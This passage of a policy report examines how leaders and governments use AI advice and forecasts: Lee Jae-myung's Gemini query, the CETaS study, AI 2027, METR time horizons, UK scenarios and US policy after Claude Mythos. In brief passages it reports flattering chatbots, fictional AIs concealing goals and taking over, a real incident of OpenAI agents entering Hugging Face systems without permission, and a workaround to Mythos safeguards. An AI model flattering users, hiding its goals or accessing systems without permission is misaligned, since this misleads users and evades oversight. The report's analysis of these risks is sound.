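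| *Chosun Ilbo* | Whether it is right for them to attend | It is unusual, and in principle they are not among those who attend |
| Jang Dong-hyeok, opposition leader | Lee's own criminal trials, halted when he took office | "Of course they should resume" |

One opposition lawmaker accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". But Kim's question leaned the other way, and the answers Lee and Kim received can both be right, since a president may have the legal power to do something that damages public trust. The dispute was largely about whether to end a custom, which a correct answer about the law could not settle. 观察者网's *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Chosun Ilbo*'s report, notes that the prosecutor general had not attended a cabinet meeting in the 25 years from 2000.

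Lee had been calling for the agencies' chiefs to attend since January, so Gemini did not advise him on that decision. He said he cited the chatbot to show that his critics were wrong on basic facts, not because he lacked the answer. This fits the earlier pattern of leaders using analysis to persuade others. However, Lee published the answer, so his opponents could test it within days, which nobody can do with whatever Trump asks.

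Joanna Bryson, a researcher on AI governance, discussed the case in an interview with a Korean journalist. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, Bryson (2026) argues that there is no simple way to monitor whether a leader uses AI well, so powerful people need to be surrounded by others who can hold them to account. Bryson also thinks leaders should say where their information comes from, and includes the prompt and the name of the system on the slide when showing an AI-generated image in a talk. But a chatbot's answer may not be based on the sources it lists, so somebody still has to read them.

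### Tools for civil servants and analysts

Governments have mostly given their staff AI for more routine work. Min reports that the European Commission introduced GPT@EC in 2024 to help staff draft and summarise documents. In August 2025 OpenAI offered the entire US federal workforce a year of ChatGPT for $1. The company cited a pilot in Pennsylvania in which public servants reportedly saved about 95 minutes a day on routine tasks.

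Rules on civil servants' use of AI vary between countries. Hosford (2026) reports in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* that Irish departments allow some AI tools but forbid using them to generate answers to questions from members of parliament or the media. Britain is moving towards wider use. Koopman (2026) reports in *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants* that the country's AI minister ordered changes to guidance that had urged civil servants to limit their use of AI.

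The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications for the US government, wants AI to search its data much faster, as some tasks now take days or weeks (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). This would help analysts find information rather than advise them. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that no person was involved in writing it, and that Ellis expected "AI co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years.

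Ellis also said that these AI co-workers would help with basic tasks and would not do analysts' thinking for them, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The two may be hard to separate, because whoever writes an intelligence report has to decide which facts matter and how confident to sound, and both choices can influence a president.

The AI tools that governments supervise most closely are mainly used to draft, summarise and search. When leaders get AI advice on what to do, it comes from chatbots they consult informally, and no analyst checks the answers first.

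### How senior British officials reacted

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of how such advice might be received. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, commissioned it from CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. The study examines how analysts should present ministers and senior officials with "AI-enriched" intelligence, meaning findings that come wholly or partly from machine learning.

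Between June 2023 and January 2024, researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mostly analysts and other government staff. They then ran an exercise with 16 senior officials from several departments and agencies. The officials had to respond to a fictional threat to an election, using invented results from a plausible AI classification system.

The officials examined the AI's findings much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable relying on a model whose reasoning nobody could interpret, and they wanted other sources to confirm its results. A minority asked for technical details, such as how the developers had trained the model and how it had been used before. The group was willing to let AI findings trigger an investigation, but not to take high-stakes action based on them alone.

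The officials also trusted AI more to identify events than to work out causes. This is a problem for the proposal because the most useful forecasts for a decision are about causes. A minister might accept that there is an 8% chance of a major cyberattack but doubt that an outside test would cut it to 3%, and only the second claim is a reason to require the test. The officials were right to trust AI less on causes, since AI forecasters have done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

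The exercise had no comparison group that saw the same findings from a human source, so the extra scrutiny is the researchers' judgement, not a measured difference. Hughes and colleagues also warn that people may behave differently when they know someone is watching. That could help explain why these officials demanded so much assurance while Kristersson and Kyle consulted consumer chatbots. People are also likely to be more careful about a threatened election than about a second opinion. The researchers expected officials to ask for less assurance as AI became a familiar part of everyday life.

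They advised giving leaders a simple summary, with technical details available on request. Analysts would start with several measures of a model's reliability, reduce them to two (its accuracy and its past consistency), and combine those into a single confidence rating. This suits busy people, and one interviewee thought a report had failed if reading it took any skill. But a single rating could hide the distinction that mattered most to the officials in the exercise, between spotting events and explaining them. A system that is good at spotting events but poor at explaining them might get a middling rating, which would lead officials to trust it too little for the first task and too much for the second.

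The researchers also recommended basic training in AI for decision-makers and short optional briefings by experts before important meetings. They thought that avoiding AI carried risks too. British standards require intelligence assessments to be comprehensive, and an agency that ignores a tool capable of finding important patterns may not meet that requirement.

### Too much trust, too little, and flattery

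A little knowledge of AI may make people trust it too much. The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in 2024 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, saw advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly too reluctant to follow its advice. People with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

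The participants were members of the public, not security professionals, and those who knew more about AI may also have differed in other ways. Still, the result raises a doubt about short training courses, because a briefing could give a minister who knows almost nothing about AI just enough knowledge to be overconfident.

Experienced people can also hesitate. In a simulated Taiwan crisis that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in 2024, participants put off decisions while they examined the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations. This delay is sensible if there is time, but it gives up some of the speed that makes AI attractive in a crisis.

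The order in which people receive advice also matters. Hughes and colleagues warn of anchoring, people's tendency to stay too close to the first number or claim they hear. If an AI report predicts an imminent attack and human analysts later conclude that the risk is low, a leader may remain more alarmed than the evidence justifies.

Another danger is sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran experiments with more than 1,600 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their lives with an AI model. People who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use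 it again.

The last finding is worrying for anyone trying to get leaders to use AI, although personal quarrels are different from policy and newer models may flatter less. In the chain of steps at the start of this report, the tool has to be accurate and the leader has to believe it. Flattery makes a tool less accurate in a way that makes leaders more likely to believe it. A ministry that judged tools by how often ministers returned to them could choose the most flattering one.

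A leader's position may make flattery worse, because chatbots respond to what users reveal about themselves. Kyle began his question about podcasts by telling ChatGPT that he was the secretary of state. A minister who writes "I have decided to require testing; is that wise?" also reveals a decision already made. The minister's staff could check for flattery as they would for political pressure, by asking whether requiring testing is wise without mentioning the decision.

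### Would leaders stop thinking for themselves?

The scenario planner who commented on Forethought's designs worried that even an accurate and honest tool might leave leaders worse at making decisions. If a computer did the planning, staff with unwritten practical knowledge would no longer be in the room to suggest other options.

The commenter also described a slower effect. Many British civil servants, especially senior ones, are trained to think about the future so that they can take part in these exercises. If a tool took over the exercises, the training would look like an unnecessary expense. Officials might then think less about the long-term effects of their everyday decisions. This loss would be hard to notice, because each scenario from the tool might look better than the one it replaced.

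Leaders who take advice from AI may be doing what leaders have always done, which is to rely on others to make sense of the world for them. In *AI and expertise*, an article published by the CIA, the counterintelligence analyst Martin describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating their senses and their "sense-making". A president, for example, cannot attend another government's private meetings. But finding out what a rival is planning is different from working out how to respond, which is what leaders practise in scenario workshops.

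How much practice people lose by using a tool also depends on what the tool replaces. A minister with a week to decide on a testing rule probably would not have held a workshop. If the tool replaces a briefing note and a few phone calls, it takes away little shared thinking, but it could take away a lot if it replaces a two-day exercise with the heads of five departments. The commenter did not think any of these problems was fatal.

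Designers could also build tools that ask questions before giving a forecast. Such a tool might ask the minister to write down an estimate of the risk, name the most likely way the policy could fail, and say what a critic in another department would object to. Writing the estimate first should reduce anchoring, and a group could answer the questions together. Some of the people Hughes and colleagues interviewed similarly suggested that AI could challenge analysts' assessments and offer alternative views. Any leader can already use a simple version of this, such as Kristersson's question about thinking the complete opposite.

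This is promising but needs testing. Researchers could randomly give some teams of officials finished scenarios, others a tool that only asks questions, and others no tool. Months later, every team would plan for a new problem without AI. If the teams that had received finished scenarios did worse, the commenter's worry would be justified. Comparing the original plans would miss this effect, because those plans would reflect the tool's contribution as well as the officials' skill.

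Published track records would help with a different problem, knowing how much to trust a tool. They could reassure officials who are too sceptical and restrain those who are too trusting. One CETaS interviewee thought a record of past uses would help analysts judge a model's accuracy. But a score for short-term forecasts is little help in judging a chatbot's answer to a question such as whether Sweden should do the opposite of its neighbours, because there is no outcome to score the answer against.

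Leaders could also consult several models. For important questions that are hard to answer, Bryson tries several independent models, preferably from different countries and built on different knowledge. The benefit depends on how independent the models are. Suppose each of three models gives a wrong answer 20% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be wrong in 0.8% of cases. But if half of each model's mistakes come from a flaw they all share, such as the same misleading articles in their training data, all three will be wrong in about 10% of cases. A minister who saw three models agree could then be far too confident in their answer.

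Consulting more models would not have settled the Korean dispute either, because the politicians got different answers largely by asking different questions. Lee would have learned more if he had asked Gemini both his own question and his opponents' before making up his mind.

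## How have AI scenarios and trend reports been received in government?

Other people often choose which accounts of AI's future reach leaders, whereas leaders choose for themselves what to ask a chatbot. Since 2024, researchers have published several detailed scenarios and measurements of AI progress, and some very powerful people have read them. How these readers have responded is the closest thing so far to a test of whether forecasts about AI influence the people who steer its development.

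Someone in power may read a document, cite it, or decide differently because of it. Only a changed decision would complete the fourth link in the proposal's chain, and that is much harder for outsiders to observe than reading or citation.

### AI 2027 and the vice president

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to automate its own research, and China steals one of its models. By late 2027 OpenBrain's newest system is secretly pursuing goals of its own. Readers choose between two endings. In one, the company keeps racing to build more advanced AI, which eventually destroys humanity. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control of its AI, but a handful of people gain immense power.

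The scenario's numerical forecasts are in its appendices, and its plot details are much less certain than a casual reader might think. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland said the team had given maybe a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals its fictional AI develops, because any specific guess about those goals would be unlikely to be right.

The AI Futures Project's follow-up post, *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, reported that almost a million people had visited the scenario's website within a few weeks. Team members had spoken at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists, and they invited people who work on AI policy to play through the scenario as a wargame. The post did not name any decision that the scenario had changed.

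The most powerful known reader of Kokotajlo's paper is Vice President JD Vance. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo (Douthat 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). When Douthat interviewed Vance later that month, Vance said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He worried that Americans might then end up "enslaved" to AI that China controlled.

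Readers of *AI 2027* disagreed about whether Vice President Vance's response to it was good news. Some thought it was a real achievement for a vice president to consider a pause at all, because American officials have treated new technologies as a contest with China for more than a decade. Others thought Vance had absorbed a story about beating China, since rivalry with a Chinese company drives most of the plot and only the American AI ever has a chance of being safe. They believed an official who has to choose between pausing and staying ahead of China will always choose to stay ahead.

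The interview can't settle the argument, partly because Douthat, not Vance, brought up the pause. Vance also cared about competition before the scenario appeared. In February 2025 he told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry (Fortune, 2025). *AI 2027* may have strengthened that view, but he already held it. Nobody seems to have asked him about a pause before he read the scenario, so there is no earlier answer to compare.

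By September 2026 Vance sounded more hesitant. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) describes his unease about certain uses of AI and about people treating it as a person. This is different from worrying that AI with hidden goals could escape human control, and he doesn't mention any connection to *AI 2027* in his remarks.

A reasoning tool might have helped with Vance's question about China. He needed two conditional forecasts, one of China's response if America paused alone and one of its response if each country could check on the other. A story with two endings can lead a reader to ask that question, but it can't supply the probabilities needed to answer it.

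### Did the scenario encourage a race?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of predictions that human-level AI is near, thinks *AI 2027* did real damage. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He argued that the United States had built its AI policy around a fantasy, that the White House took its cues from podcasts that covered the scenario favorably, and that Washington had adopted many of its talking points. In his view, such stories also advertise AI companies, which can raise more money if investors think superhuman AI is imminent.

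A frightening story about an AI race could plausibly have helped the companies that wanted to race. But Marcus presents the claim about the White House as his impression ("as far [as] I can tell"), and he does not identify a policy that would have been different without the scenario. Vance's speech in Paris shows that the administration already wanted to win the AI race.

The authors had tried to prevent this reading by writing that they were not mixing prediction with recommendation and that they hoped the events described would not happen. Many readers still drew a recommendation from the scenario, and those who already wanted to beat China could find plenty of support in the plot.

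In July 2026 the group published its own recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. Axios' *First look* reports that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China. AI companies would disclose everything except their model weights so that outsiders could check their work. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* but not the plan, calls it a wish list on his blog, not another prediction (Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*).

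The plan answers Vance's question much more directly than *AI 2027* did, since both countries would slow down and each could verify that the other had. Its authors did not expect governments to embrace it, but Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right thing "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". Semafor reported criticism from accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. Some sympathetic readers also had doubts. The first commenter on Tremlett's forum thread *AI 2040* (2026) wrote that they had "always struggled to understand who these are supposed to be for", and doubted that such scenarios suited politicians and policymakers.

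### Situational Awareness

Earlier, in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays of about 165 pages that argued openly for staying ahead of China. He extrapolated past growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and concluded that AI able to do an AI researcher's job was strikingly plausible by 2027. He thought millions of automated researchers might then make a decade of progress in a year. He wanted AI companies to guard their secrets much more closely, and expected the US government to take charge of the effort by 2027 or 2028.

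Ivanka Trump recommended the essays online in September 2024, but she held no office. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which gives Congress non-binding advice, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI before China could. Aschenbrenner had a similar programme in mind and may have influenced the recommendation, but the commission exists to study competition with China and could easily have reached the same idea without him.

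### Time horizons as evidence for officials

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives officials a measurement rather than a scenario. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then give the same tasks to an AI model. The model usually succeeds on short tasks and fails on long ones. The model's "time horizon" is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

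In March 2025 METR reported that the best model had a time horizon of about an hour, and that the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. That is near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Going from one hour to 16 requires four doublings, which would have taken more than two years at the old pace.

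An official can take in that trend from a single chart, but may easily misunderstand it. Anthropic wrote that the model "could work for" at least 16 hours, but the figure describes how long the tasks would take a person, not how long the model can run on its own. The model may finish them much faster, and it fails on half of them. In METR's 2025 study, the tasks that models could complete 80% of the time were only about a fifth as long as those they could complete half the time. A minister who thinks the model can be left alone for two working days will trust it too much.

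The chart also doesn't show what a government should do. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead used time horizons to predict when AI could replace an AI company's software engineers. In their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they acknowledge "huge weaknesses" in this approach, because it is unclear which time horizon would be long enough, or whether any would. The chart is even less useful to a minister who wants to know the chance of a major cyberattack.

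A government could make the measurement more useful by deciding in advance what result would trigger action. For example, it could require outside tests once any model's time horizon passes 60 hours. If the best model is at 15 hours and the time horizon doubles every four months, officials would have about eight months to prepare. This would work only if METR could write enough long tasks to measure a 60-hour time horizon.

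Other measured trends have reached legislators directly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. In his account of the hearing, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), he notes that Anthropic's Claude could speed up a small model's training code 3-fold in May 2025 and 52-fold in April 2026. These figures support his argument that AI's abilities are growing faster than people's ability to control it, but they measure only AI's abilities.

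### The forecasts move later, then earlier

Some officials treated the year in *AI 2027*'s title as a firm prediction. It was meant as the single most likely year, which can be much earlier than the year by which the forecast event has an even chance of happening. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to 2027, 15% each to 2028 and 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2029.

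The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complains that several newspapers confused the two kinds of date. It also includes a table of two of its authors' past estimates of the date by which AI would have an even chance of outperforming top human experts at virtually all tasks.

| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
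| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Newspapers exaggerated the change, but within nine months the estimated dates did move later by two to four years. Marcus treated this as proof that the scenario had been wrong all along, and described the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan as angry at having been misled.

Then the estimates began to move earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for AI that could replace an AI company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to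 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

Their main reason was a new estimate from METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. METR would not have been surprised by an overall factor from 1.3 to 3, so AI's contribution could be from about 1.2 to 2.5.

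These changes both help and hurt the forecasters' credibility. Good forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and this group publishes its old estimates and grades its own predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. The scenario had predicted that a model would score 85% on a well-known coding test by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. The scenario had also slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue.

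That record compares well with others. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. An official who relied on superforecasters would probably have been further off than one who relied on *AI 2027* and allowed for some delay.

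On the other hand, less than three months before the November update, a speed-up as large as METR's estimate implied had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of the group's model. The authors acknowledge that they do not know why the model was wrong. They had also published a graph with the scenario that contained an error very few officials could have found themselves. Models' coding time horizons were growing at only 66% of the pace shown in that graph, but they were on schedule compared with the trajectory it should have shown.

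The November update doesn't prove the scenario was right, either, because a new forecast by the same people can't confirm an old one. AI taking over AI research would confirm it.

Officials can protect themselves from these swings by asking how likely the AI is to arrive before their own deadline, instead of asking for a single date. Suppose a testing law takes two years to prepare. In January 2026, the chance of the AI arriving before the law was ready might have been 15%, even with an even-odds date of 2030. That could be enough to justify starting work, but a minister who heard only "around 2030" might have thought there was plenty of time. If work had started in January, the November forecast would have been a reason to speed it up.

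### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have also asked for evidence. They backed the *International AI Safety Report* after the first global AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The report reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, chairs it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 with contributions from about 100 experts, including nominees from 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD.

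The report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt rules that turn out to be unnecessary, while those that wait for proof may act too late. It makes no policy recommendations, which helps governments that disagree about regulation to accept the same summary of the science but leaves the hardest part of the decision to the reader.

Its official status did not guarantee it much influence. The 2025 edition was published in time for the Paris summit, where Vance warned against regulation in his speech. He had probably settled his position before he arrived, and the report reviewed the evidence carefully but made no proposal that he had to accept or reject.

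The report may do more good through people who write policy papers. An official who would hesitate to base a briefing on a story by former OpenAI staff can safely cite the report. It also includes measurements from other groups. For example, the second edition, published in February 2026, reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. But this caution makes the report slow, and an annual report on a technology that changes within months is soon out of date.

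### Britain's official scenarios

The British government has tried to make scenarios part of its officials' normal work. In June 2026, its Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which sets out five scenarios to help policymakers test their assumptions. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reports that the office built them around five major uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people adopt it, and how countries compete.

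| Scenario | What AI can do | What makes it difficult for Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Slow burn" | Automates many digital tasks, but remains weak at some important ones | Little economic gain |
| 2. Competition at the frontier | Several countries and companies have powerful AI | Widespread malicious use, because attack outpaces defence |
| 3. People stay involved | Could do most remote work by 2030 | Countries agree safety standards but struggle to verify them |
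| 4. Rapid automation | Can do most remote work from 2029 | Many office workers lose their jobs, and most profits go overseas |
| 5. Take-off | Outperforms experts at nearly all mental work from 2029 | AI with hidden goals controls critical systems |

The fifth scenario closely resembles *AI 2027*. In it, the United States leads, China is close behind, and both neglect safety in an arms race while their AI systems conceal their goals. The office may not have taken the idea from *AI 2027*, since researchers already knew of the danger. But the scenario now lets British officials plan for a loss of control without having to defend the idea as their own.

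Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, wants the scenarios to become a "shared baseline" for all departments. The report recommends that officials test their plans in each scenario and look for actions that would help in several. It also suggests "backcasting", in which a team chooses a future it wants and works backwards to find the steps that would lead there.

The minister's testing rule might cause delays for little benefit in the first scenario, but in the fifth it would need to be working before 2029. If a law takes two years and hiring skilled testers takes another year, the minister would have to start in 2026. One sensible response would be to hire the testers now, because they would be useful in most of the scenarios, and to draft a law that parliament could pass quickly if the fifth began to look likely.

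McLean stresses that the scenarios are not predictions, so officials must judge how likely each one is. A department might give all five equal weight, or prepare only for the most comfortable one. A forecasting tool could help by estimating the probability of each scenario and updating it as evidence arrives. The scenarios are too recent to expect much evidence that they have changed decisions, but the government could collect some by asking each department which plans it changed after testing them against the scenarios.

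### Which kind of document reaches officials?

| | Vivid story | Measured trend | Official scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | *AI 2027* | METR's time horizons | *AI Scenarios 2030* |
| Main advantage | People in power read it and remember it | New results regularly confirm or contradict it | Departments have permission to use it, and instructions |
| What outsiders can check | Its dated predictions, one at a time | Each new measurement | Whether departments change their plans |
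| Likely mistake | Taking the plot as advice, or the title as a deadline | Thinking the AI succeeds every time | Treating all the futures as equally likely |

The public record doesn't link any government decision to these three examples. As with Cosmic Bazaar, this is only weak evidence of failure, because governments seldom explain what persuaded them. A story may also influence officials slowly, by making an idea familiar enough for them to discuss without embarrassment.

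The three are less independent than they look, because the *AI 2027* team built its later forecasts partly on METR's measurements and the *International AI Safety Report* draws on the same kind of data. An official who sees a story, a chart and a report agree may be seeing the same evidence three times. The formats also work well together. A story can make an official care about a danger, a trend can show whether it is getting closer, and a planning exercise can turn the concern into a list of actions.

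Kokotajlo combined these when he testified at the same Senate hearing as Hobbhahn. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he estimated a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. He asked the government to require much more openness from AI companies and to redirect computing power away from the race to automate research. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly spend about half of their computing power on AI research and development, and Kokotajlo suggested reducing that share to a figure such as 10%. Unlike the scenario he had published 17 months earlier, the testimony gave legislators both a probability and specific policy proposals.

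The senators still disagreed about Vance's question. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Joni Ernst, a Republican, said China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. The hearing's main example came from a real event rather than a forecast. That July, OpenAI's agents had entered the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, without permission.

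## What changed US policy on AI in 2026: forecasts or a demonstration?

The Trump administration spent 2025 removing rules on AI safety. In June 2026 it set up a scheme for the government to examine the most powerful models before companies release them. Many of the same officials were in office throughout and had been hearing forecasts of dangerous AI for more than a year. Shortly before the change, Anthropic built a model that was unusually good at breaking into computers. The episode is therefore a useful test of whether forecasts or demonstrated abilities do more to change policy.

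### From revoking safety tests to arranging them

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked a Biden administration order directing AI companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government. The next month, Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In June, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In December, Trump issued an order against state AI rules. The order also created a Justice Department task force for lawsuits over AI, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

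On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and reported that the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected companies so that they could repair their software first.

Senior officials had begun to react before the announcement. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) reports that Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, questioned the heads of several companies about AI security a week before the release. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* describes an April call on which Vance told company heads, "We all need to work together on this." A White House briefing on Mythos had increased his concern. The two accounts list different participants, so there may have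 been two calls. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* reports that Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve held an urgent meeting with bank chiefs about the model on the day of the announcement.

On 17 April Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The government was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let the military use its software for every lawful purpose. But one official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models.

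By early May the White House was considering a formal review of new models. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, said developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). Wiles rebuked him on social media. Officials settled on a voluntary scheme in which companies would give the government access to a model up to 90 days before release.

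Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. Between the previous night and that morning, three opponents of the order spoke to him: David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both head AI companies. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that the signing was called off hours before the ceremony. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a revised version, which mainly cut the 90 days to 30.

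### How much did the order change?

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers only cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough to be covered. Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. It also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

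*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that concern about Mythos barely changed the administration's general approach. Most major developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models, so the executive order mainly extended an existing practice to more agencies.

But the government soon went further. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) reports that Anthropic released two more models from the Mythos family, with added safeguards, on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to both. News reports said that a company and the government had found a way around some of the safeguards. Anthropic could not easily tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and they were still offline at the end of the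 month.

Officials finished the details of the voluntary scheme in August but did not publish them, CBS News reported in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the result as a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. The administration had changed its practice more than the order suggests, but companies and voters could not see the rules.

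### Talks with China

The June order also helped open talks with China, which had been on hold while the administration settled its own policy. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Bessent could now explore a similar arrangement between the two countries. The talks planned for September were the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

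Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington that month and agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Bessent had focused on the channel in meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House did not make clear which incidents would be serious enough for either side to use the channel.

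When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.

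The two governments now have a place to discuss Vance's question of whether China would pause if America did, but they have not announced any limit on AI development or any way to verify compliance.

### Three explanations

One explanation is that Mythos's demonstrated ability changed US policy when forecasts had not. Another is that earlier forecasts had prepared officials to understand what Mythos meant. Political consequences, rivalry between agencies and trusted messengers may have mattered more than either the demonstration or the forecasts. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each explanation fits the main events.

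| Event | Demonstrated ability | Earlier forecasts | Politics and messengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials changed course in spring 2026, not in 2025 | Well | Badly | Badly |
| A government testing centre already existed | Badly | Fairly well | Badly |
| Trump cancelled the order on 21 May and signed it on 2 June | Badly | Badly | Well |
| The order covers only cyber abilities | Well | Badly | Partly |
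| The government restricted two models three days after their release | Well | Badly | Partly |

Mythos best explains the timing. Even Sacks, who had accused AI safety advocates of fearmongering, said the danger was "more on the real side" this time, as Boak and O'Brien (2026) report in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*. By 19 May, Vance was saying the administration wanted to promote innovation and also address cybersecurity threats, according to Fortune (2026), a very different message from his speech in Paris.

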